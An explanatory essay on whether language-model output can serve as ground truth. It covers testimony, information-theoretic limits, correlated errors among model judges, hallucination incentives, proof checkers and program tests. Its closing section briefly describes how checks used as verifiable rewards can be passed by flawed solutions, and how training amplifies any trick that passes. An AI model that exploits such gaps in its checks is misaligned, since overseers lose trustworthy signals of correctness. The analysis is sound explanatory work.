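# AI-generated text as a source of truth, and the case for human judgment of model outputs

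## What a source of truth is, and how language models produce text

A source of truth is whatever people use to settle what is correct, such as a measurement, an answer key or an official record. People now use text from large language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, in this way. Developers have models label data and grade other models' answers, and some readers treat a chatbot's reply about a date or a dosage as final. Generated text is text that a language model wrote, even if a person edited it later. People disagree about whether generated text can be the standard for judging other claims, labels or training data, and whether a person still has to decide which of it to accept.

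### Ground truth and its two uses

*Ground truth* means the answers or labels that people treat as correct and use to evaluate a model or a claim. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, trace the term to remote sensing, where scientists have used it since the 1960s. To find out whether an aerial image showed wheat, someone had to go to the field and look. Machine learning adopted the term without requiring anyone to check the labels by direct observation.

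In machine learning, the ground truth is usually a set of labelled examples that developers use to train and grade a model. One standard dataset describes mushrooms by their physical features and labels each as edible or poisonous, following an Audubon Society field guide. A developer can train a program on some of the labelled mushrooms, then hide the labels of the rest and count how often the program's answers match them. A score of 95 percent would mean that the answers matched 95 percent of the hidden labels, which is slightly different from being right about 95 percent of the mushrooms. The dataset labels mushrooms of unknown edibility as poisonous and doesn't record which ones they were, so a program that correctly called one of them edible would be marked wrong.

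The choice of labels can greatly change a model's accuracy score. Högberg and colleagues describe a model that sorted the surface of Mars into 14 terrain types with 74 percent accuracy. When they regrouped the same pixels into five broader types and trained a new model, accuracy was 92 percent. The right labels depend on which kinds of terrain the people choosing a rover's landing site need to tell apart.

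The other use of a ground truth is to settle a disputed claim, and here it is often a document. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots in May 2025 for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, without web search. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different title, year and university. Opening the dissertation shows that all three titles are wrong, whereas comparing the answers shows only that at least two are.

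Practitioners disagree about how closely "ground truth" must be tied to the world. For *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth*, Offenhuber (2025) spoke with machine-learning experts and reviewed recent literature, and found that some writers use the term for the best available measure of something external. Others use it for whatever labels people or programs assign. In the second usage, a model's labels can be ground truth just because a developer has decided to use them that way, which leaves open whether they are any good.

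### True, verifiable, and evidence

A sentence is true if things are as it describes them. It is verifiable if a reader can find what it says in the cited source. It is evidence for a claim if learning of it should make a reasonable person more confident that the claim is true. These properties often occur together, so they are easy to confuse.

Wikipedia's verifiability policy, as worded in April 2024, separates verifiability from truth. An older version stated the rule as "verifiability, not truth". Even an editor who is sure of a fact must find it in a reliable published source before adding it. The editor who wants a sentence included must supply a source that directly supports it. If two editors disagree about whether it does, the relevant passage should be quoted so that both can read it.

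A sentence can be true or verifiable without being both. If a reputable newspaper misprints a date, a sentence repeating that date is verifiable but false. If an editor remembers an event that nobody wrote about, a sentence describing it may be true, but readers cannot check it.

An observation E is evidence for a claim H if E is more likely when H is true than when H is false, that is, if the ratio P(E | H) / P(E | not H) is greater than 1. If the ratio is exactly 1, observing E doesn't change the probability of H.

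Suppose a program guesses a person's birthday by picking one of 365 dates at random, and it prints "4 October". The chance of printing that date was 1 in 365 whether or not the person was born on it, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The output is therefore no evidence of the person's birthday, even though about one run in 365 will print the right date.

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. If one of the answers had been correct, a reader would have had no more reason to believe it than the wrong ones.

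Most answers from a model are not random draws. When thousands of pages repeat a fact, a model's output tends to match those pages, and the ratio can be far above 1. But a reader may be unable to tell such an answer from a random draw, because the two can look exactly alike.

*Provenance*, the record of where a statement or a piece of data came from, would help to tell them apart. A temperature reading is more useful with the time, place and instrument attached. According to Offenhuber, data can work as evidence only if someone can trace a chain of custody back to their origin. A citation is a simple form of provenance. Under Wikipedia's rules, editors may not cite one Wikipedia article in support of another. They have to find the sources the article cites, confirm that those sources support the claim, and cite them instead.

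### How a model comes to produce text

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, divides development into stages, from collecting data to monitoring a released product. For the question of truth, the important detail at each stage is what the model's output is compared with.

To train a language model, developers start by collecting an enormous amount of text. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 reports more than 10 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. The sources include public web archives, pages that Anthropic's crawler collected, licensed material, physical texts and some users' conversations.

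Much of a language model's information about the world comes second-hand, from training text in which people recorded what they saw, measured or worked out, along with their mistakes. That text ends at a date called the knowledge cutoff. Anthropic gives June 2026 as the cutoff for Claude Fable 5.1, whose documentation it published that September.

Part of the collection is *synthetic data*, here meaning training data that a model produced. Offenhuber uses the term more broadly to include simulations and records that statisticians have blurred for privacy. Anthropic's summary for Opus 5 lists synthetic text and images, some of them from models that the company never put on the market. In distillation, a common method, developers train a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Data produced by models are one step further from what the original writers observed, and repeated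 training on them can lead to model collapse, a loss of accuracy or variety.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a minimum for what developers disclose in summaries like Anthropic's. These summaries describe where the training data as a whole came from, but do not connect a particular answer to a specific page.

**Pre-training.** The model then learns to predict the next token from the tokens before it. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey of research on false output, describes this as the usual objective. For example, the model learns how often "president" appears with "Obama" compared with "Trump", according to an explainer in *Communications of the ACM*.

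The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then computes a penalty, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the token that did come next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was 50 percent and about 4.6 if it was 1 percent. The program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the penalty, and repeats this across all the training text. The result is a base model, whose probabilities approximate the distribution of that text.

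The training penalty measures how well the model predicts the text, not whether the text is true. If a page gives the wrong year for a battle, the model lowers its penalty by predicting that wrong year. Truth influences the model only to the extent that true statements are more common in the text or fit better with the rest of it.

**Post-training.** A base model continues text, so developers train it further to answer questions well. They may fine-tune it on example answers. They also use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward can come from different sources.

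In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward reflects people's preferences. Anthropic, for example, engages crowd workers through data platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Facts about the world affect the reward only through what raters already know or look up. A rater who picks the more convincing of two answers without checking either gives very little information about which is true.

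In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the reward depends on a criterion that a program can apply. Developers use it for tasks such as mathematics and coding. The program might compare a final number with an answer key, run code against a set of tests, or pass a formal proof to a proof checker. These checks tie the reward more closely to correctness, but only for what they cover. Code that passes its tests may still do the wrong thing on an input the tests left out.

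When someone asks a question, the trained model computes probabilities for the next token. The software typically picks a token at random, with likelier tokens chosen more often, then adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because of this random choice, called sampling, the same model can give three different birthdays for the same man. Many current models write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before the final answer. This often improves the answer, especially on mathematical problems, but the model produces the steps in the same way as the answer, without any new observations.

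**Retrieval.** Products such as ChatGPT combine a model with other software, which can usually search the web. In retrieval-augmented generation, the software fetches web pages or database entries when the user asks a question and adds them to the model's input. The answer can then draw on events after the model's training cutoff and cite a page that the reader can open.

Retrieval still gives the model access to documents, not to the things they describe, and some of those documents may themselves be generated text. The model also samples its answer as before, so the sentence beside a citation can differ from what is on the cited page. A claim is verifiable in the sense defined above only if someone could open the page and find it there, so a link alone does not make it verifiable.

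### Checking what comes out

A *hallucination* is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact, such as the invented dissertation titles. Some writers count only false statements, while others count any statement without a basis in the training data or the prompt, so rates from different studies may not measure the same thing.

A *verifier* is anything outside the generating model that accepts or rejects its outputs, such as a person, a program or another model. The Communications of the ACM explainer describes a technique in which researchers have a model score its own text and discard the low scorers. This can be a useful filter, but the model is not a verifier because it is judging its own outputs. A *model judge* is a language model that grades or labels text in place of a person. It counts as a verifier if the text came from a different model.

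*Human arbitration* is a person's decision, after looking at the evidence, to accept or reject a model's output. The term is narrower than "human in the loop", which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses for arrangements where people review and approve a system's actions before it carries them out. An employee who approves forty summaries without opening a source is nominally in the loop but has not arbitrated any of them.

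### Three views, and where they part

On one view, evidence for a claim in generated text must come from a source or observation outside the model, so a second answer from the same model does not count.

A different view is that any reliable check will do. If a proof checker or a well-tested model judge accepts correct outputs and rejects wrong ones often enough, requiring human review adds cost and perhaps errors.

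Others hold that machines should draft and people should decide. A model may write the text, find sources and flag doubtful passages, but a person looks at the evidence and takes the decision. The views overlap in places. Someone can deny that generated text is evidence for itself and still be content with a proof checker. They part on four points:

- Training over generations: whether models trained on the output of earlier models get worse, and whether preventing that takes human writing and human selection or only a good automatic filter.
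- Labelling: whether a model's labels can stand as ground truth where developers used to pay people for them.
- Fact-checking: whether a machine can be trusted to decide that a source supports a claim, or whether a person has to open the source.
- Human arbiters: how often people catch the errors put in front of them, and whether there are enough competent people for the volume of text that models now produce.

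## The view that generated text is never evidence for itself

People who take the strictest view of generated text argue that a generated sentence is not itself a reason to believe what it says, though they accept that language models are often right. Their arguments draw on the nature of testimony, information theory and the statistics of how models learn.

### No witness and no speaker

People learn much of what they know from what others tell them, which philosophers call testimony. If a neighbour says the bridge is closed, most listeners believe it without going to look, since the neighbour was there and would be embarrassed to be wrong. A language model has not seen the bridge, although some of the people who wrote its training text may have. According to *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026), a model inherits the artifacts of testimony without the standing of someone who testifies.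 The paper also predicts that training preserves the general patterns of a practice better than the details a checker needs, such as who made a statement and what would count against it.

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that a machine cannot testify. They draw on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that asserting something makes the speaker responsible for giving reasons and behaving accordingly. In Brandom's example, a two-year-old walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire, but makes no move to grab a favourite toy and flee. The child has produced the sentence without grasping what it commits a speaker to. Sparrow and Flenady add that nobody can hold a machine morally responsible for what it does, a premise most writers on AI ethics accept. If both premises are right, a machine cannot assert anything, and its outputs can give a reason for belief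 only when a person accepts responsibility for them.

The 2025 forum post *LLM-generated text is not testimony* makes the more practical argument that readers want to ask a writer follow-up questions, remember who was wrong before, and trace a claim to whoever first made it. Suppose David wants to ostracise Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob are both relying on Eve, David has only one independent source. Generated text usually lacks the record of sources that would let him discover this.

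Some philosophers argue that chatbot output is bullshit in Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning speech produced without regard for its truth. On their account, a chatbot either has no intentions, and so doesn't intend to convey truths, or has intentions that its design directs at producing text that reads as though a person wrote it. They accept that such text can be right more often than chance, but they apply the label to true outputs as well as false ones because the same process produces both. The argument fits current models less well than models trained only to continue text, because training with verifiable rewards favours correct answers in mathematics and coding.

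One objection is that people also repeat what they read. A chemistry teacher who gives the atomic weight of gold has not measured it, but can usually name a textbook and will look the number up if a pupil questions it. The teacher's advantages over a model are a matter of degree, since a model that links to its sources has some of them and a teacher who has forgotten where the number came from has lost some.

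A more damaging reply is that something can be good evidence without being a speaker. People sensibly rely on thermometers, which make no assertions and can't be held accountable for their readings. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) uses an older distinction between informants, whom people engage with as speakers, and mere sources of information, such as thermometers. It argues that in practice people treat AI systems as informants on factual matters. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) denies that current systems can make assertions, but allows that they may transmit knowledge in some other way.

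Others would change the theory of testimony. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, objects that philosophers have built the concept around human speakers. A 2026 thesis, *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, weighs such revisions against keeping the concept and modelling AI systems as if they were testifiers. Neither approach changes the question of whether generated text is evidence for what it says.

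An output is evidence if the model is more likely to produce it when it is true than when it is false, and this likelihood ratio doesn't depend on whether anyone takes responsibility for the output. If someone has checked a model's answers to a certain kind of question and found 95 percent of them right, the next answer of that kind is evidence. Reliabilists, who judge a belief by how often the process behind it gives true results, would agree. A manager who accepts responsibility for a generated report without reading it can be blamed for its errors, but has not made it more accurate.

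So the testimony argument fails if it means that model outputs can never support a belief, but it does show that those outputs can't establish the model's reliability on their own. Someone has to check them against an independent source, just as a thermometer has to be compared with another instrument, no matter how many readings it has given. A model found reliable on one kind of question may not be reliable on another.

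### An output cannot add to its inputs

The second argument is about information. Let W be the fact in question, C everything that developers used to train the model (including feedback from raters), P the prompt and Y the output. The mutual information I(W; Y) measures how much learning Y reduces uncertainty about W on average. It is zero if W and Y are independent.

The software computes Y from C and P, plus some random numbers for sampling that have nothing to do with W. The fact can therefore influence the output only through the training data and the prompt, which is written W → (C, P) → Y. A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, then gives

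I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; C, P).

Processing data cannot increase the information they carry about something else. A related result is I(W; Y | C, P) = 0, which means that someone who already had the whole corpus and the prompt would learn nothing more about W from the output.

Nobody has read ten trillion tokens, so for an ordinary reader the output may be the quickest route to information that was already in the corpus. The inequality also ignores the work of computing. A mathematical proof adds no information to its axioms in this sense, because it follows from them, yet mathematicians learn a great deal from a new proof. The inequality therefore doesn't rule out a model producing text that is true and new to everyone who reads it, but it does mean that the model cannot corroborate its own sources. If the newspapers in the corpus misprinted a date, a model that repeats the date provides no independent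 evidence for it.

Retrieval partly solves this problem. With a retrieved document D, the limit becomes I(W; C, P, D), which can be much higher. An instrument reading or the result of running some code can raise the limit in the same way. But the extra evidence is in the document, so a reader who wants it should open that.

### When agreement counts

People often check an answer by asking again or asking a different model. Suppose the correct answer to a question is equally likely to be yes or no, and a source that is right 90 percent of the time answers yes. The probability that yes is correct is now 90 percent. A second source, also right 90 percent of the time, answers yes too. If the two make errors independently, both are right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both are wrong with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Given that they agree, the probability that yes is correct is 0.81/0.82,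 or about 98.8 percent.

If the second source copied the first, the two would agree whether or not the claim was true, so the probability stays at 90 percent. The same applies to David's two accusers if they both relied on Eve.

Asking one model repeatedly is closer to copying. The samples are separate random draws, but they come from the same model, so twenty identical answers mostly establish what that model tends to output. Resampling can still help reveal guessing. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, which was a good sign that it was guessing. Resampling works less well on what *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls self-consistent errors, which look exactly like knowledge because the model gives an equivalent wrong answer in its default response and in all 15 random samples.

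Checking a model's output with another company's model is of limited help, because the models learn from overlapping text and developers train them in similar ways. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often pairs of models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. Across 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions, the average was 60 percent, against the one-third expected if each had picked a wrong option at random. Across 349 models on a harder set, it was 42 percent, against about 13 percent expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

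Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even models that erred independently would share more mistakes than random choice among wrong options predicts. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, therefore used other models' mistakes to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. Their 38 models still made the same mistakes more often than expected by chance after this adjustment. Tieman and Markou also compressed the models' answers to unrelated open-ended prompts to estimate how differently each pair organised its text. Even the most different pairs shared more errors than expected, though the excess was about half that of the most similar pairs.

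Recent models still tend to make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better response in each of 400 pairs where the preferred response was already known. Each model was right 91 to 93 percent of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, on a scale where 0 means no correlation and 1 means they fail on exactly the same items. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

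If each source has error rate e and their errors have correlation ρ, both are wrong with probability e² + ρe(1 − e). In the example, e = 0.1, and with this correlation of ρ = 0.56, both are wrong with probability of about 0.06 and both are right with probability 0.86. An agreed answer is then right with probability 0.86/0.92, or about 93.4 percent. Agreement from the second model therefore raises the probability from 90 percent to 93.4 percent, while agreement from an independent source would raise it to 98.8 percent.

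Hossain and colleagues also convert correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). By this measure, their three leading models are equivalent to 1.4 judges, and a panel of ten judges built from five smaller open models is equivalent to 3.5. On a second dataset, where the task was to pick the safer of two responses, the three leading models averaged 71 percent and their majority vote scored 68 percent.

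Some of this correlation may come from wrong labels in the answer key. Good judges will all disagree with a wrong label, so they will appear to fail together. This distorts the results most for judges with few real errors. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10 percent of the labels at random, and the correlation among the ten weaker judges hardly changed. That finding is less reassuring about judges that disagree with the key only 8 percent of the time.

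Still, the pattern turns up in quite different tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but knowing which one to trust would have required the answer key. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It gives the usual range for human forecasters as 0.1 to 0.3.

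The best evidence against this view comes from mathematics. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had one model write 12 solutions to each problem and compared ways of choosing among them. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, choosing the model's most common answer gave 11 correct answers. Choosing the answer favoured by a panel of four models from different developers, each of which had solved the problem separately, gave 17. This was the highest score possible, because the model had written no correct solution to the other 13 problems.

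Part of the reason is that answers in that competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so two models that err independently will rarely give the same wrong answer, whereas on yes-or-no questions two wrong answers always match. On multiple-choice, graduate-level science questions, the panel's advantage was too small to distinguish from chance. All four models gave the same wrong answer on 3 percent of the science questions and 14 percent of a broad general-knowledge test, but on none of the competition problems.

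Agreement between different models is therefore evidence, but it is usually weaker than you would expect from the number of models that agree. How much weaker depends on the models and the type of question, and estimating this requires a set of answers that people already have good reason to trust. Hossain and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of such answers before relying on any vote.

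### Why training produces plausible errors

The third argument is that training itself leads models to produce false statements that resemble true ones. Kalai and colleagues show this by linking generating text to a simpler task, deciding whether a given statement is valid.

Imagine a pile of statements, half of them valid ones from the training text and half drawn at random from the set E of plausible errors. A language model can sort the pile. It accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. If V is the set of valid statements, then

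generation error ≥ 2 × sorting error − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to the statements it accepts and the share of the training text those statements make up.

A model that cannot tell valid statements from false ones will generate errors. If it accepts a false statement, it has given that statement a probability above 1/|E| and will sometimes generate it. If it rejects a valid statement, it has given that statement too little probability. In a calibrated model, the missing probability must be on other low-probability statements, mostly false ones, because false statements far outnumber valid ones.

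Birthdays are a clear case because they follow no pattern. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and knowing a thousand other birthdays doesn't help. Kalai and colleagues use an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing: the share of items that appear exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next item will be new. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, there are probably many more that never appear, and a base model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem subtracts δ and two smaller terms from this figure. With a billion training examples, the two smaller terms total about one percentage point. Einstein's birthday appears many times, so models seldom get it wrong.

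The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, so with real text the rate should be higher. In an earlier version of the theory, which Kalai and Vempala published in 2024, a "fact" is anything the source documents might contain, as *Innovation* (2026) points out. A model trained on Wikipedia would then hallucinate whenever it produced a statement that Wikipedia lacks, even a true one, but not when it repeated one of Wikipedia's mistakes.

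Later training could remove many of these errors, but the usual tests discourage it. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns nothing, so guessing is better even with a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Of ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Developers who select models by these scores will tend to select models that guess. Adding search doesn't change the incentive, because guessing still earns more points on average whenever the search finds nothing useful.

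The obvious objection is that developers can train models to abstain. Kalai and colleagues agree, and propose that test instructions state a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90 percent likely to be right. They also reject the idea that hallucination is inevitable in general, because a program that used a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate.

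*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) claims to prove that hallucination is inevitable. The proof lists all possible models and all possible questions, then defines the truth so that the first model is wrong on the first question, the second model on the second, and so on. But it counts any output other than the defined answer as a hallucination, which would include "I don't know". It establishes that no model can answer every question correctly, but a model could still avoid giving false answers by abstaining.

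Abstaining well is hard because the model needs a usable signal of when it is likely to be wrong. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, tested 16 such signals on five models from 2024 and 2025, including token probabilities, agreement between samples and the model's stated confidence. They scored how well each signal picked out the answers to discard, with 0 for random choices and 1 for perfect ones. The best signal scored 0.64 on clear questions with a single right answer. When they mixed in ambiguous questions and questions with several right answers, none scored above 0.43. For example, a model asked to name a desert animal can give a different correct answer every time.

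Newer models may well do better, but a reader cannot tell from an answer alone whether the model abstains when it is unsure. Someone has to find out how often it is right when it does answer, by checking its answers against something other than the model.

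## The view that any reliable check will do, human or not

On the second view, people can rely on an output if it has passed a check that seldom lets errors through, whether a person or a model wrote it. The check on a model's answers has to come from outside the model, but a program can do it instead of a person.

### Reliabilism

The view is a form of reliabilism. In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) set out to explain why people ordinarily count some beliefs as justified and others as unjustified. Conee and Feldman, in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, summarize such theories as holding that a belief is justified if and only if the process that produces it reliably leads to true beliefs. Seeing and remembering usually qualify, and wishful thinking doesn't. This definition doesn't require the source to understand what it produces, or the believer to be able to defend the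 belief.

For generated text, the process can be a model plus a checker, and the combination can be a good source even when the model alone is a poor one. Suppose a model gets hard problems right 10 percent of the time, and a checker accepts every right answer and one in a thousand wrong answers. Out of 10,000 answers, the checker accepts 1,000 right ones and 9 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right about 99 percent of the time.

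The author's quality still matters a little in this example. If the model were right only once in 10,000 answers, the same checker would accept about ten wrong answers for every right one. The author stops mattering only when the checker accepts no wrong answers.

Conee and Feldman object that reliabilists have to say which process they mean. The same answer about inheritance can be described as the result of asking a chatbot, asking one particular model, or asking that model about Colombian law, and each of these processes may have a different success rate. A proof checker largely avoids the problem because it applies the same few rules to every proof. It is much less clear which track record should count for a chatbot's answer about yesterday's news.

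### What a proof checker accepts

Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical statements and proofs as code. The definitions used in a statement usually come from a shared library called Mathlib. Software expands the proof into a long chain of elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions or earlier results by one of a fixed set of rules. If any step fails, the kernel rejects the proof.

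A proof assistant's kernel checks a proof without any information about who wrote it, because the proof contains everything the check requires. But a listener who hears testimony about a bridge, and can't go and look at it, has to consider who is speaking.

Some results are short enough for readers to see this for themselves. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge asked Claude Fable 5 about the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns maps built from polynomials, and uses the Jacobian determinant, which measures how much a map stretches volume near each point. It holds that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map must be reversible. NDTV's *AI Cracks 87-Year-Old Math Mystery That Had Stumped Mathematicians Since 1939* (2026) gives the model's counterexample, which turns three numbers x, y and z into three others:

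- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, which any algebra program can confirm. But the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0), so nobody can tell from that output which input produced it. A reader can check this by hand in a few minutes, and the check would be the same if a student had found the formula.

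### The invariant subspace problem

Most results can't be checked with just a pencil. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published Claude's solution to the invariant subspace problem, which concerns infinite-dimensional spaces such as ℓ². The members of ℓ² are infinite lists of complex numbers whose squared sizes have a finite sum. A bounded linear operator turns each list into another, preserves addition and scaling, and never stretches a list by more than some fixed factor. A subspace is invariant if the operator sends each of its members to a member of the same subspace. The question was whether every such operator has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. A subspace is closed if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members.

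Claude built an operator that has none. According to Chip.pl's *Claude rzuca wyzwanie matematyce* (2026), the construction joins larger and larger finite-dimensional spaces. It uses operators that reduce everything to zero when applied enough times, then adds small disturbances so that the whole system approaches a single operator on ℓ².

*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an independent check of the Lean proof. The auditors rebuilt the proof from its source files and traced all 55,855 definitions and results that the main theorems depend on. They looked for placeholders, which let an unfinished proof compile, and for extra axioms, which could assume the conclusion. They found no placeholders and only Lean's three standard axioms. Three separately written kernels accepted the proof. One of them correctly rejected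 it when the auditors left one of the three axioms off the permitted list.

The auditors also had to read the statement. In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read had built operators of this kind on Banach spaces, a broader class in which vectors have lengths but not necessarily angles. A Lean proof about some Banach space would have passed the same kernels and settled nothing new, so the auditors unfolded each definition and confirmed that the theorem is about ℓ². They also deleted the word "closed" from the formal statement and found that the proof no longer passed. The altered statement is false, because any non-zero list and its repeated images generate an invariant subspace smaller than ℓ², though not always a closed one.

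In 2023 Enflo circulated an argument that every operator on such a space has a closed invariant subspace, and Charles Neville circulated another. Claude's counterexample contradicts both. The case strongly supports the second view, because a reader going by reputation would have believed Enflo, who had solved the Banach-space version, over a language model.

### Whether the theorem is the one people asked about

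A proof assistant's kernel verifies that a proof proves its formal statement. The specification problem is whether that statement expresses the question people had in mind, which can be easy or hard to determine.

In November 2026, Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis about 17 million lines long. Checking that it proved the right statement was easy because Mathlib already contained a definition of the hypothesis. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities used two separate comparison tools to confirm that the theorem matches that definition exactly. Because the definition came first, nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof.

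Yang–Mills theory was harder. Physicists use it to describe the strong nuclear force, among others, but nobody had shown that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. In an announcement quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), OpenAI dates its models' written proof to 9 September 2026. It postponed release until the Lean version was ready because the work was long and complex. It then gave the material to a committee of five physicists.

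Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the physicists checked that about a million lines of Lean code corresponded to the problem, and did not claim to understand the written proof fully. They did not try to follow all 1,147 pages of it. The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they had to devise stronger tests, which the proof passed. In their view, a computer determines whether the formal proof is valid, and the hard question is whether the theorem is the one announced.

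*The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on a physics blog at Columbia University, disputes their answer. It cites the official description of the prize problem, by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, which rules out "weak existence", meaning an argument that some limiting theory exists without establishing enough of its properties. The post argues that OpenAI's proof is of this kind. Jaffe is on the committee, and Witten calls the proof a "very important milestone". The dispute is over whether OpenAI has solved the existence half of the prize problem, and running Lean again can't resolve it.

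Part of the difficulty is that physicists have no agreed definition of a quantum field theory. *Formalization of QFT?*, an earlier post on the same blog, discusses a team that formalised a much simpler theory, defining a field theory as a probability measure that satisfies five axioms. The team could have used an older definition based on correlation functions, but the post's author thinks that would have made the proof too easy. A kernel can check proofs that use either definition, so someone has to choose between them.

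The formal proof may also differ from the text that people read. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, came with both a paper and a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge compared the two and found that they don't correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Lean's check of the code therefore doesn't show that the steps in the paper are correct.

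Proof checkers don't assign credit either. The list of 55,855 dependencies in the invariant subspace proof shows which library results the proof uses, but not whose papers suggested the approach. Douglas and colleagues found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind its construction. Mint traces the techniques to Tadeusz Balaban, who developed them in the 1980s, and Witten believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished the job by the 1990s. Fournier-Facio makes a similar complaint in Scientific American, saying that OpenAI seemed to overlook two recent papers in its press release on another problem. None of this makes the theorems less reliable, so a reliabilist can treat credit as a separate question of fairness, though one that people still have to answer.

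### Program tests

Programmers more often use tests. Each test consists of an input and the result the program should produce. Software runs the program on the input, compares the actual result with the expected one, and reports a pass or a failure. Like a kernel, the software needs no information about the program's author.

Unlike proofs, tests cover only the cases someone included. Suppose a program should sort lists of numbers, and the tests check that "3, 1, 2" becomes "1, 2, 3" and "5, 4" becomes "4, 5". A program that sorts correctly but also deletes repeated numbers passes both tests, even though it turns "2, 1, 2" into "1, 2". Adding random tests can still miss rare faults. A fault that affects one input in a thousand has about a 90 percent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of getting through 100 random tests.

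A team can sometimes replace the tests with a proof that a program behaves correctly on every input. That removes the gaps between test cases, but the specification can still be incomplete. If the specification for a program that sorts numbers says only that the output must be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input, each appearing the same number of times.

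### Verifiable rewards

These checks are also useful in training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a developer gives the model a problem and has it write, say, 16 solutions. A program scores each solution 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. In one common method, the training software subtracts the group's average from each score. If 4 of the 16 pass, the average is 0.25, so each passing solution gets 0.75 and each failing one gets −0.25. The software then makes the tokens in the passing solutions more likely and those in the failing solutions less likely. If all 16 fail, every adjusted score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

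The program replaces the people who would otherwise rate the answers. It costs little, doesn't get tired, and its results don't depend on how confident the prose sounds. It can also check more text than people could ever read. Jacobs reports in *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* that OpenAI ran as many as 10,000 agents over 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem.

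The reward is only as reliable as the check, though. If the program compares only the final number with an answer key, a solution that reaches the right number through a mistake earns the full reward. Training can also make a small gap in the check matter much more, because any trick that passes becomes more likely in the next round.

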